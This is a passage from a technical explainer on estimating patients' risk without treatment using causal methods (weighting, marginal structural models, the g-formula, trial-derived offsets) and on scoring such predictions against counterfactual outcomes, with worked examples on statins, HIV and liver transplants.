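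Randomised trials provide a better check. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* notes that randomisation supports exchangeability by design, whereas exchangeability cannot be tested in observational data. Researchers can therefore analyse their records as if they came from a trial and compare the result with that of a real trial. Before estimating the risk of cardiovascular disease without statins, Boyer and colleagues used data from an American study of 6,814 adults to imitate a trial of continuous statin use against none, and compared the result with published trials.

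A match with a trial makes serious confounding less likely. But the comparison is usually between average effects, so errors for different kinds of patient could cancel out. Trials also tend to have strict entry criteria and short follow-up, so they may offer no benchmark for the older or sicker patients, or the ten-year risks, that a model is meant to cover.

None of these checks will make the assumption exactly true, so it matters how badly the methods perform when it is somewhat false. Keogh and van Geloven ran simulations in which they violated exchangeability or positivity, or used the wrong form for the weights, and then estimated how accurate a model's predictions were. The weighted estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were closer to the truth than unweighted estimates from people who happened to follow the treatment plan. When the researchers generated the data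 in a different way, the weighted estimates were closer in 52 of 64.

### Which "no treatment" did people have?

Consistency fails most often because "untreated" can mean several kinds of care. Suppose half of the 100 untreated severe patients had weekly check-ups and a 30% risk, while the other half went home without follow-up and had a 50% risk. Their average is 40%, as before, which is too low for a new patient who will have no follow-up and too high for one who will have check-ups. Boyer and colleagues think hidden versions of a treatment are particularly likely in electronic health records, which collect treatment information passively. Researchers can look up what else the untreated patients received, then either define "untreated" more narrowly or accept that the prediction applies to the usual mixture of care.

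People may also behave differently if they know that no treatment is available. Someone who can't get statins might eat more carefully, in which case a prediction based on people who could get statins would overestimate their risk. Van Geloven and colleagues don't consider this a serious obstacle in most clinical settings.

Interference is a bigger problem for infectious diseases. *Quantifying excess TB prevalence among people living with HIV on ART*, a study in Zambia and South Africa, acknowledges that HIV treatment may affect how tuberculosis spreads through a community. If treatment reduces the spread, untreated people benefit from having treated neighbours, and their recorded risk is lower than it would be if nobody were treated. The researchers assumed this effect was too small to matter for their estimates of individual risk. Comparing untreated people in communities with high and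 low treatment coverage would give some indication of its size, although such communities may differ in other ways. The recorded risk can still be right for one person considering going without treatment while everyone else carries on as before.

### People who always get treated

*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* points out that researchers can check positivity directly, unlike the other assumptions. They can count how many people of each kind went untreated. But 20 yes-or-no facts define over a million kinds of people, so researchers usually estimate each person's chance of going untreated and look for values near zero.

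Many statements of the assumption also require everyone to have some chance of being treated. That matters for measuring a treatment's effect, but not for estimating the untreated risk from untreated people alone. If the doctors had given none of the 500 mild patients the drug, we would simply have observed all 50 of their events. (Researchers who also use what happened after treatment started, and model the drug's effect, do need treated patients.)

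If the doctors had instead treated all 500 severe patients, the records would contain no outcomes for untreated severe patients, and the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. Averaging the outcomes of the untreated patients would then give a risk of 10% when the true risk was 25%. This kind of average usually underestimates the risk because the patients whom doctors always treat tend to be those at highest risk. A hospital can create an always-treated group by adopting a risk model and treating everyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off.

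When records include no untreated patients of a certain kind, more data will help if the gap arose by chance, but not if doctors always treat such patients. In the second case, researchers can either restrict the model to other patients or extrapolate. Restricting the model may lose little if nobody would consider withholding treatment from the excluded patients anyway. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives two radiotherapy examples of when extrapolation might work and when it can't. A model built on adults might give reasonable predictions for teenagers if risk changes smoothly with age, but a model that uses tumour location can't make a prediction for throat tumours if its data included none.

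The problem gets worse over time because the untreated group shrinks at every visit. If a fifth of the patients who are still untreated start treatment each year, 11% remain untreated after ten years, and each counts as about 9 people. If half of those still untreated in a high-risk group start each year, one in 8 remains after three years, which is enough for a large study to work with. After ten years only one in 1,024 remains, and that patient's outcome has to represent all 1,024. van Geloven and colleagues therefore advise that researchers may have to shorten the prediction period. If every patient of a certain kind has started treatment by the end of the first year, the records contain nothing about their untreated risk after that.

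## How is an untreated-risk model built?

To estimate an untreated risk, researchers must remove the effect of treatment from the records of people who received it. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) screened about 5,000 papers from before 2020 and found 13 that used causal methods to predict outcomes under an intervention. Ten estimated both the risk and the treatment's effect from observational records. The other three took the effect from other sources, such as randomised trials.

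### Estimating everything from the records

Suppose we want the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke for someone who never takes statins. One approach is to follow each person in the records only until the day they start a statin. Censoring people this way assumes that, among people who looked alike at baseline (the day of the prediction), those who start a statin have the same prospects as those who don't. This assumption is unlikely to hold if doctors prescribe statins when a patient's cholesterol goes up.

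Weights can correct for this if the records include the reasons for prescribing. Researchers divide the follow-up into periods, such as years, and use each person's latest measurements to model their probability of starting treatment in each period. They end a person's follow-up when that person starts treatment, and weight those still untreated by one divided by their probability of having stayed untreated so far. They then fit a survival model to the weighted records, using only predictors known at baseline.

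Censoring discards everything that happens after treatment starts. A marginal structural model keeps it. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, give each patient a weight that is the product, over all visits k, of

P(A_k | earlier treatment, X_0) / P(A_k | earlier treatment, X_0, …, X_k)

Here A_k is the treatment the patient actually had at visit k, X_0 is what the doctor knew at baseline, and X_k is what the doctor measured at visit k. The bottom line is the probability of the patient's treatment given everything measured so far. The top line keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. The researchers then fit a weighted model of the outcome:

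log odds of the event = β_0 + β_X X_0 + β_A0 A_0 + … + β_AK A_K

The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To get a new patient's untreated risk, the researchers enter X_0 and set every A to zero. This is safer than setting treatment to "no" in an ordinary model, because the weights remove the recorded differences between treated and untreated people.

Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with two visits and one risk factor (say, cholesterol). Half of the patients were on treatment at each visit, and those with higher cholesterol were more likely to get it. Treatment at either visit halved the odds of the event. The researchers built four models and used them to predict risk for new patients who would never be treated, with a rule that recommended treatment for anyone whose predicted risk was above 40%.

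| Model | Patients above the 40% threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Uses only people untreated at the first visit | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the first visit as a predictor | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

The second and third models account for treatment at the first visit but not at the second, and they miss about half of the patients whom the last model identifies. Only the last model predicted untreated risk accurately in these simulations, but its inputs included the variable that determined who got treated, which real records may not contain.

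The study then applied the method to nearly 3 million patients in England, of whom 5.7% started a statin during follow-up. The marginal structural model put 26.2% of patients above the 10% risk threshold for statins, compared with 22.6% for a model that ignored statins started later. It also estimated that statins cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%, well short of the 25% reduction in risk found in trials. Patients who didn't take their pills could explain part of the gap. But the model left out cholesterol and smoking, both of which influence who gets a statin. If the people who started statins were at higher risk because of factors the model left out, its estimates of untreated risk are still too low.

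Weighting requires a model of how doctors choose treatment, whereas the g-formula requires a model of how patients' health develops. *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) used the g-formula to predict five-year mortality among 6,707 US veterans with HIV who had never taken antiretroviral drugs. During follow-up, 994 of them died.

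The researchers first modelled how the veterans' CD4 counts, viral loads (the amount of HIV in the blood) and chances of dying depended on their history and treatment. They then used these models to simulate the whole group's next five years, month by month, under three strategies. In one, everyone started treatment within three months. In another, people started after an AIDS diagnosis or once their CD4 count fell below 350. In the third, nobody started. Finally, they fitted a prediction model to each set of simulated outcomes, using only the veterans' baseline data.

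The published coefficients allow a comparison for one kind of patient, a veteran with about average age, CD4 count and viral load, no hepatitis C, and no HIV diagnosis in the past year.

| Model | Five-year risk of death |
|---|---|
| Conventional model, fitted to the actual records | 18% |
| Everyone starts treatment at once | 13% |
| Everyone starts after AIDS or a low CD4 count | 14% |
| Nobody ever starts | 31% |

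The conventional model ranked patients about as well under each strategy (c-statistic, or AUC, of 0.70 to 0.73) as it did in the real data (0.71). But its predicted risks were too high under the first two strategies and too low if nobody started treatment. A low CD4 count is a much stronger sign of high risk without treatment, and the treatment that veterans actually received had weakened this link.

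The new models were well calibrated, but they were tested on outcomes simulated with the same formulas that had produced their training data. A more informative check was to simulate the treatment pattern that actually occurred. The conventional model performed about as well in that simulation as in the real records, which suggests that the simulated course of the disease was realistic. This check does not test whether the records contain everything that influenced treatment.

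### Borrowing the effect from a trial

If trials have already measured what a drug does, researchers can put that effect into the model instead of estimating it. The usual tool is an offset, a term in a regression whose size the researchers fix in advance:

log odds with treatment = log odds without treatment + β

Here β comes from the trial, and the rest of the model comes from the records. The drug has the same relative effect on everyone, but its absolute benefit varies. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (van Amsterdam and Ranganath, 2022) gives the example of a drug that halves the odds of cardiovascular death. It lowers a 60-year-old smoker's ten-year risk from 40% to 25%, but a healthy 50-year-old woman's risk, which is below 1% without the drug, falls by less than half a percentage point.

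In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used an offset to correct for statins started after baseline. They split each person's follow-up at the first statin prescription and assumed that statins lowered the rate of cardiovascular events by 25% from then on. Suppose similar people have 20 events in 1,000 person-years without statins and 15 events in 1,000 person-years with them. Ignoring statins gives a rate of 35 events in 2,000 person-years, or 17.5 per 1,000. With the offset, each year on statins counts as three-quarters of a year, so the rate is 35 events in 1,750 person-years, or 20 per 1,000, which is the correct untreated rate.

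The study covered 1,678,727 people in England aged 40 to 85, about 14% of whom started statins during follow-up. The correction raised the average predicted ten-year risk for 65-year-olds from 17.3% to 18.5% in men and from 9.9% to 10.4% in women. It made little difference to treatment decisions, because the share of people above the 10% threshold rose only from 55.6% to 57.1% in men and from 33.5% to 34.8% in women. The correction was largest for people in their sixties, but many of them were already above the threshold because of their age.

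### When can a trial's effect be carried over?

The method assumes that the treatment works about as well in ordinary practice as in the trial. Xu and colleagues knew who had a prescription but not who took the pills. If many patients stopped, the true reduction was smaller than 25%, and the corrected risks are too high. The method also assumes the same relative effect for everyone, however long they have been on the drug. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath give some support for this kind of assumption, citing a review of 125 meta-analyses in which odds ratios varied less between trials than absolute differences in risk did. But most trials are too small to show whether the odds ratio differs between kinds of patient.

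The effect must also be the right kind of average. A trial usually reports one odds ratio for all its patients, whereas the offset needs the odds ratio among patients with the same predictors. These can differ even in a perfect trial. Suppose half of the patients are at moderate risk and half at high risk:

| | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | The drug divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
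| Moderate risk | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| High risk | 90% | 50% | 9 |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% | 5.4 |

The drug divides the odds by 9 for every patient, but by only 5.4 in the trial as a whole. This happens because the odds ratio is non-collapsible, meaning that the overall figure isn't an average of the figures for the groups. A model that used 5.4 would understate the drug's effect on both kinds of patient. The gap between the two figures is small when the event is rare. It grows as the predictors get better at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, which is also when individual predictions are most useful.

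Van Amsterdam and Ranganath propose estimating the treatment effect while fitting the model, with a penalty if the model's predictions, averaged over the whole population, imply a different overall odds ratio from the trial's. In their simulations, a model fitted without this penalty needed at least 71% more patients to reach the same precision.

A model that takes its treatment effect from randomised trials still needs exchangeability. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath proved that hidden confounding can bias the untreated risk even when the offset is exactly right. In a commentary on the statin study, Sperrin and colleagues wrote that the offset method avoids the usual assumptions about observational data, but this is true only of the treatment effect.

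For example, the thousand patients with identical charts had 165 recorded events, and we know that the drug halves the risk. The model gives all of them the same untreated risk r, so the 500 untreated patients should have 500r events and the 500 treated patients 250r. Setting the total equal to 165 gives r = 22%. This is much closer to the true 25% than the ordinary model's 16.5%, but still too low because the doctors chose the sicker patients for treatment.

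### Three methods compared on the same patients

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods of predicting risk under an intervention, using PREDICT, the New Zealand cardiovascular model, and the records of 453,451 people. The first method is non-causal and just changes the model's inputs, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". The second estimates the intervention's effect by weighting the same records, and the third takes the effect from published studies. The table gives the risk with each intervention divided by the risk without it, so a figure below 1 means the risk is lower with the intervention.

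| Intervention | Non-causal | Weighting | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

For smoking, all three methods gave similar estimates. The median smoker's five-year risk was 3.9%, and the estimated risk after stopping was 2.5% with the non-causal method, 2.7% with weighting and 2.8% with the published effect. The researchers think the first two estimates were close because the model's predictors included most of the confounders.

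The non-causal method was closer than weighting to the published effects in the other four rows, but this is only weak evidence in its favor. For cholesterol drugs, the researchers changed "no medication" to "medication" and also lowered the patient's cholesterol to a healthy level. When they changed only the medication, the ratio was 0.97, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from entering a lower cholesterol value.

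Weighting did badly in this comparison, and its estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of stopping smoking ran from 0.20 to 1.20, partly because only 2,019 smokers were known to have quit. Both methods that relied on the New Zealand records made blood pressure drugs look harmful, and the researchers attribute this to confounding that remained after adjustment. The published effects are an imperfect standard because some measure slightly different interventions. All three methods also started from the ordinary model's estimate of risk under current practice, not a true untreated risk.

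### What happens when the patient comes back?

An offset model that works at the first visit can give wrong predictions at the second. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 who starts taking blood pressure drugs and returns with a reading of 130. If the doctor enters both the drugs and the new reading, the model counts the benefit of the drop twice. The offset already includes the drugs' full effect on risk, which comes mostly from lowering blood pressure.

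The error also affects the untreated risk. The researchers describe a hypothetical patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a blood pressure of 140. An offset model estimates her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them. Three months later, she is taking the drugs and her blood pressure is 120. Nothing else about her has changed, but the model now estimates her risk at 15.0% without the drugs and 11.1% with them.

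Sperrin and colleagues developed three alternatives and tried them on the records of 4 million people in the UK. The simplest, the unexposed mediator model, uses the patient's last blood pressure reading before starting the drugs. Jane's reading stays at 140, so her risks stay at 17.5% without the drugs and 13.0% with them. The model assumes that her blood pressure would not have changed by itself. It also becomes impractical when there are many treatments, each affecting several measurements.

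The modifiable risk factor model estimates the effects of many interventions through the changes they make to blood pressure, body mass index and non-HDL cholesterol. The researchers derived a fixed effect for each measurement from published studies. For example, each extra point of blood pressure raises the rate of cardiovascular events by 2.5%. A doctor can then estimate the effect of a diet from how much it is likely to change the three measurements. The main assumption is that a ten-point fall in blood pressure lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a pill or from exercise.

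Holding these effects fixed made the predictions less accurate. The integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.005, or half a percentage point. For a tenth of the people, the gap was at least 1.4 percentage points.

The two-component model reduced the index to 0.001. It uses an ordinary predictive model for the patient's risk at the first visit and applies the fixed effects only to changes since then. Jane's risk starts at 16.9%, and it would be 13.5% if drugs lowered her blood pressure to 130. But every later prediction depends on measurements from the first visit. The date of that visit may be arbitrary, and its records may get lost. In both models, the starting figure is the risk if the patient stays on their current medication. This is an untreated risk for Jane, who takes nothing at first, but not for someone already on statins.

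The researchers acknowledge several limits. Many of the effects they used are averages of the unsuitable kind described above, and they entered them as if they were known exactly. They also calculated the calibration figures assuming these effects are correct. When they checked calibration by weighting instead, the two-component model looked miscalibrated, but the weights were so extreme that they didn't trust the result. Having no lifestyle intervention is also much less clearly defined than not starting a statin.

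A companion project has used these techniques to develop CHARIOT (2025), a tool for comparing ways of preventing cardiovascular disease.

### Which method should researchers choose?

An ordinary model may be good enough where later treatment is rare or has little effect. Otherwise, the choice of method depends largely on whether there are good trials. For blood pressure drugs or statins, a treatment effect taken from a trial is probably safer to use than one estimated from routine records, which can even have the wrong sign. An offset can also help where doctors treat every patient of a certain kind, because researchers can work backwards from those patients' outcomes to their untreated risk.

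Without a suitable trial, researchers must rely on records. Censoring with weights is the simplest option if they need only the untreated risk and enough people stay untreated to the end. A marginal structural model also uses data from the treated years, but researchers must then model the treatment's effect correctly. The g-formula suits strategies that depend on how a patient's condition develops, such as starting HIV drugs at a certain CD4 count. It requires detailed measurements over time and a believable model of each measured variable.

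If doctors will use the model repeatedly for the same patient, Sperrin and colleagues recommend the unexposed mediator model when there are only a few treatments and their effects are known. When there are many treatments, they prefer the modifiable risk factor model, unless the two-component model is substantially more accurate and the application needs that accuracy.

The 2021 commentary on the statin study advises using a trial's effect alongside one estimated from the records. This is good advice because the two approaches tend to fail for different reasons. In New Zealand, the estimated effect of blood pressure drugs was a 16% increase in risk based on the records and a 27% reduction based on the trials. A team that used only the records would have had no second estimate to check the first against.

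## How can a prediction be scored against outcomes that never happened?

Researchers usually check a model's predictions against recorded outcomes. For a model of untreated risk, this comparison is missing for anyone who had the treatment, because their outcome without it never happened. Keogh and van Geloven point out that none of the 13 studies in the 2021 scoping review assessed how well its predictions under intervention performed.

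### Two tests that pick the wrong model

Suppose two models predict the untreated risk of the thousand patients with identical charts. Model A gives every patient a risk of 16.5%, the event rate in the records, while Model B gives every patient 25%, the correct untreated risk.

The easiest test compares each model's predictions with all 1,000 recorded outcomes. Model A predicts 165 events and 165 occurred, so its ratio of observed to expected events is a perfect 1.00. Model B predicts 250, so its ratio is 0.66 and it seems to overestimate the risk by half. Model A also has the better Brier score, 0.138 against 0.145. The wrong model scores better on both measures because every event that the drug prevented is counted as a false alarm by Model B.

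The same problem can make an accurate model look unfair. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical school that uses a model to decide which students need a tutor before an exam. Every student who has a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it flagged had a tutor and passed.

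The other common test uses only the untreated patients. Treatment didn't affect their outcomes, but 400 of the 500 are mild cases. The 500 had 80 events, while model A predicts 82.5 and model B predicts 125. Model A scores better again, this time because the test includes so few of the severe patients, whom doctors usually treat.

### Defining the right score

A fair test would compare each prediction with Y^0, the person's outcome without treatment. Write p for the risk that a model predicts. The model is well calibrated for untreated risk if

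E[Y^0 | p = r] = r for every predicted risk r

If a model is well calibrated, 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% would have the event if none of them were treated. A simpler check is the counterfactual observed/expected ratio, which divides the event rate if nobody were treated, E[Y^0], by the average prediction. A ratio above 1 means the predictions are too low on average.

The counterfactual AUC takes one person who would have the event without treatment and one who wouldn't, and asks how often the first has the higher prediction:

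P(p_i > p_j | Y_i^0 = 1, Y_j^0 = 0)

When a study records the timing of events, researchers often report the c-index. Its counterfactual version is the chance that, of two people, the one who would have the event sooner if neither were treated has the higher predicted risk.

The counterfactual Brier score is the average squared error:

E[(Y^0 − p)²]

These definitions apply even if the model is wrong or its builders didn't mean it to predict untreated risk. Researchers can therefore use them to find out how badly an ordinary model would mislead doctors who read its output as the risk without treatment.

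### Weighting

The assumptions that allow researchers to estimate untreated risk (consistency, exchangeability and positivity) also allow them to estimate these scores. Boyer and colleagues give three estimators. The first is inverse probability weighting, which for the Brier score is

(1/n) × Σ [I(A_i=0) / e(X_i)] × (Y_i − p_i)²

The sum runs over all n people in the test data. As before, I(A_i=0) is 1 for untreated people and 0 for everyone else, and e(X_i) stands for P(A=0|X_i), the probability of going untreated. Each untreated person's squared error is therefore weighted by 1/e(X_i).

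If the researcher has the ward notes that show severity, the weights are again 1.25 for mild cases and 5 for severe ones. The ranking of the two models then reverses:

| Test data | Observed/expected, A | Observed/expected, B | Brier score, A | Brier score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Untreated patients only | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Untreated patients, weighted | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.195 | 0.188 |

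Both Brier scores are worse after weighting, even though B's predictions are exactly right on average, because an event that happens to 25% of people is harder to predict than one that happens to 16.5%. A Brier score for untreated outcomes is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for comparison with the same model's score on raw outcomes.

Models A and B can't rank patients, because they give everyone the same risk. Suppose a third model predicts 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones. Its AUC is 0.64 on all recorded outcomes and 0.68 among the untreated. For the counterfactual AUC, each pair of untreated patients is weighted by the product of their two weights. If a severe patient had the event and a mild one didn't, their pair counts as 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 pairs. The weighted data contain 187,500 pairs, of which the model ranks 90,000 correctly and ties 82,500. Counting each tie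 as half a correct pair gives an AUC of 0.70.

When treatment can start later, Keogh and van Geloven score predictions with the same censoring and weighting used to build such models. Researchers must recalculate the weights from the test data, because doctors there may prescribe differently from those in the data used to build the model. The test data must also include treatment dates and every confounder, even those the model doesn't use.

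### Modelling the error, and doing both

The conditional-loss estimator doesn't need a model of how doctors choose treatment. A "loss" is the penalty for one prediction, here its squared error. Researchers estimate the average loss among untreated people of each kind, written h(X), and average it over everyone:

(1/n) × Σ h(X_i), where h(X) = E[(Y − p)² | X, A=0]

Model B's squared error averages 0.1125 among untreated mild patients and 0.2625 among untreated severe ones. Half of all patients are mild and half are severe, so averaging the two figures gives 0.1875, the same as with weighting.

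With two kinds of patient, researchers can simply count. With dozens of variables they need statistical models of e(X) and h(X), and either could be wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

(1/n) × Σ { h(X_i) + [I(A_i=0) / e(X_i)] × [(Y_i − p_i)² − h(X_i)] }

The first term is the conditional-loss estimate. The second uses the untreated people, for whom we can see the actual prediction errors, and adds the weighted difference between those errors and the ones h(X) predicted. If h(X) is right, the differences average out to zero, so mistakes in the weights don't bias the estimate. If h(X) is wrong but the weights are right, the second term corrects the first.

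Suppose the researcher scoring model B wrongly assumes that its squared error averages 0.15 for both kinds of patient, or wrongly assumes that every patient had a 50% chance of going untreated:

| | Conditional loss | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Loss model wrong | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Treatment model wrong | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.188 |
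| Both models wrong | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

In the last row, the doubly robust estimator does no better than the test that used only the untreated patients.

Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when the outcome is very rare or researchers know a lot about how doctors assign treatment, and conditional loss when researchers better understand the course of the disease. The doubly robust estimator also works well with flexible machine learning, because its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small.

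### Do the scores work when the truth is known?

Researchers can score these predictions in simulations, because they generate every simulated person's outcome both with and without treatment. In their first experiment, Boyer and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, about half of whom received a treatment that lowered a numerical outcome by 3 points. They fitted one model that ignored treatment and another that used weights to predict the outcome without treatment. They then scored both models on held-out people and repeated the process 10,000 times.

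| Average squared error | Model that ignores treatment | Model of the untreated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on recorded outcomes | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Scored with weights | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| True error without treatment | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Anyone who relied on the recorded outcomes would have chosen the model whose true error was more than three times as large. When both models had the wrong form and predicted poorly, the ordinary model again had the lower error on recorded outcomes (16.8 against 19.5) but the higher true error (17.5 against 15.0). The problem also affects model building, because researchers routinely use such scores to choose predictors and settings.

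Coston and colleagues found a similar reversal in 100,000 simulated cases, in which treatment cut the risk by 90%. Only 17% of the cases had a recorded event, but 40% would have had one without treatment. The ordinary model scored better against recorded outcomes, although the model of untreated risk was better at predicting what would have happened without treatment. The doubly robust scores came closest to the true scores.

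In a second experiment, Boyer and colleagues tested what happens when the supporting models are wrong. The true AUC was 0.784, and scoring against the recorded outcomes gave 0.742. Weighting gave 0.762 with the wrong treatment model, and conditional loss gave 0.777 with the wrong outcome model. The doubly robust estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value in both cases. Weighted scores generally varied most from one simulated dataset to the next, and conditional-loss scores varied least.

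Keogh and van Geloven simulated treatment that could start at any of five visits. Each of their 1,000 runs had a test set of 3,000 people, 53% of whom started treatment. They also generated a "perfect" version of each test set in which nobody started treatment, which gave them the true scores. They compared the true scores with weighted scores and with scores from only those people in the original test set who stayed untreated.

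The table below includes the scaled Brier score, which is the share of error that a model removes compared with giving everyone the average risk. A negative score means the model does worse than giving everyone the average risk. The "overpredicting" model was fitted to data where the event was more common than in the test set.

| Predictions for people never treated | True score | Untreated subset | Weighted |
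|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, observed/expected | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Good model, scaled Brier score | 1.2% | −3.0% | 1.2% |
| Overpredicting model, observed/expected | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Overpredicting model, scaled Brier score | −5.4% | 1.9% | −5.4% |

The subset test made the good model look useless and the bad one acceptable. Its main flaw is immortal time bias, which also comes from dropping dialysis patients who later had a transplant. This bias left the subset with too many events, whereas the untreated half of the thousand patients had too few. There is no standard correction because the error can go in either direction.

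When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke the method's assumptions, the weighted scores usually remained less biased than the subset scores, but sometimes not by much. In a version with a stronger treatment effect, they left the main confounder out of the weights, and the weighted observed/expected ratio was about 0.15 too low, compared with 0.23 too high for the subset. In another test, only about 31 of the 3,000 people were still untreated after the last visit. The weighted observed/expected ratio remained accurate, but the weighted AUC was 0.05 too high, almost as large an error as the subset's.

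### Who would die without a new liver?

Keogh and van Geloven then scored predictions for 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. Two models predicted each person's risk of dying, or of being removed from the list because of worsening health, within three years. One predicted the risk if the person received a transplant now, and the other if they never received one. The researchers built the models on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%.

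| | No transplant | Transplant now |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed/expected | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The average predictions were close to the weighted outcomes under both strategies. The model also predicted fairly well who would die or deteriorate without a transplant, but it was only slightly better than guessing at predicting who would do badly after one. A doctor with one liver to offer could therefore use these predictions to judge how urgently patients need it, but they would be little help in judging who would do best with it.

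The scaled Brier score of 66.8% without a transplant is hard to believe. If patients with higher predictions are at higher risk, a score that good implies an AUC of at least 0.83, but the reported AUC is 0.781. The subset test gave a more plausible 18.2%, so the weights may have distorted the 66.8% score.

### Heart disease without statins

Boyer and colleagues applied all three estimators to the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), the American study they had earlier used to imitate a statin trial. They selected 4,149 people who had no heart disease and had never taken statins. Of these, 288 later had a heart attack or stroke or died from heart disease. They built two models with the same predictors. One did not account for statins that people started later, and the other used weights to predict the ten-year risk without statins.

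| | Brier score, ordinary model | Brier score, statin-free model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, statin-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Conditional loss | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

On recorded outcomes the ordinary model looks slightly better, but all three counterfactual estimators favour the statin-free model. Its calibration was also better, while the ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins. The advantage is small, though. The doubly robust Brier scores differ by 0.003, and each has a standard error of 0.005 or 0.006. (The paper's text describes the counterfactual AUCs as lower than the ordinary ones, but its table shows them to be higher.)

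If the treatment and loss models are both right, the three estimates should differ only by chance. Here they differ by two or three standard errors, so at least one of those models is probably wrong. The weighting estimate looks the least plausible. A Brier score of 0.109 would be typical of an event that happens to about 12% of people, but only about 7% of the participants had an event. Statins cut risk by about a quarter in trials, so even if every participant had been taking them, stopping the drugs shouldn't have raised the rate to 12%.

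### Does the test assume what it should prove?

Disagreement among the three estimators is a warning, but agreement is only weak reassurance because they all rely on exchangeability. Suppose nobody ever finds the ward notes, and a researcher builds a model from the untreated patients that predicts a risk of 16%. The charts are identical, so testing the model by weighting gives every untreated patient a weight of 2. The weighted records contain 160 events, the same number the model predicts. Its calibration therefore looks perfect, although 250 patients would have had the event without treatment. With only the charts, all three estimators would also rank model A above model B.

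The main objection to counterfactual validation is that a hidden confounder that misled the people who built the model will also mislead anyone who tests it on similar records. Lin and colleagues, who compared three methods on the New Zealand records, call validation an outstanding challenge for this reason. The problem is more obvious when researchers take a treatment effect from trials and then assume the same effect when they check calibration, as Sperrin and colleagues did with their models for repeated visits. They acknowledge that a check that isn't circular remains hard to find.

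The tests are still useful despite this objection, because counterfactual scores can detect other problems. A model may have the wrong form, overfit its original data, or be applied to new patients who are at lower risk. The scores can detect all of these, as they did with the overpredicting model in the simulations. The test data can also be better than the data used to build the model. At a hospital that records severity, the 16% model would have an observed/expected ratio of 1.56, which would make its error obvious. Test data that contain confounders missing from the original records are therefore worth looking for.

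### Trials and sensitivity analysis

A randomised trial avoids the circularity because chance decides who goes untreated. Lin and colleagues explain in their scoping review that each arm of a trial shows what would happen to similar people under that treatment. Researchers can therefore score an untreated-risk model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes in the control arm. If the thousand patients had been randomised by coin toss, about 125 of the 500 controls would have had the event. Without needing the ward notes, researchers could have compared that total with the 82.5 events predicted by model A and the 125 predicted by model B.

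In practice, control patients may start the treatment on their own, and then researchers again have to use weights and assume exchangeability. Trials can also be too small. With 100 controls and 25 events, the 95% confidence interval for the untreated risk would be about 16.5% to 33.5%, with model A's prediction at its edge. A trial of that size could raise doubts about A, but it would be far too small to check calibration separately for different kinds of patient.

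Where no suitable trial exists, researchers can apply sensitivity analysis to the scores, as Boyer and colleagues suggest. For the thousand patients, the main unknown is again the untreated risk of the 400 severe patients who got the drug. The weighted scores use 40%, which gives model B an observed/expected ratio of 1.00. This apparently perfect calibration is fragile, because the ratio would be 0.68 if the true risk was 20% and 1.32 if it was 60%.

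The ranking of the two models is more secure. Model B has the better Brier score whenever the true untreated risk across all patients is closer to 25% than to 16.5%, which is the case if the 400 treated patients would have had a risk above about 29% without the drug. Their risk on the drug was 20%, so B is better if the drug cut their risk by at least about a third. A trial showing that the drug halves the risk in severe patients would be good evidence for B, even if the trial's follow-up was too short to test either model directly.

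## What goes wrong when a model is scored or retrained on data it has influenced?

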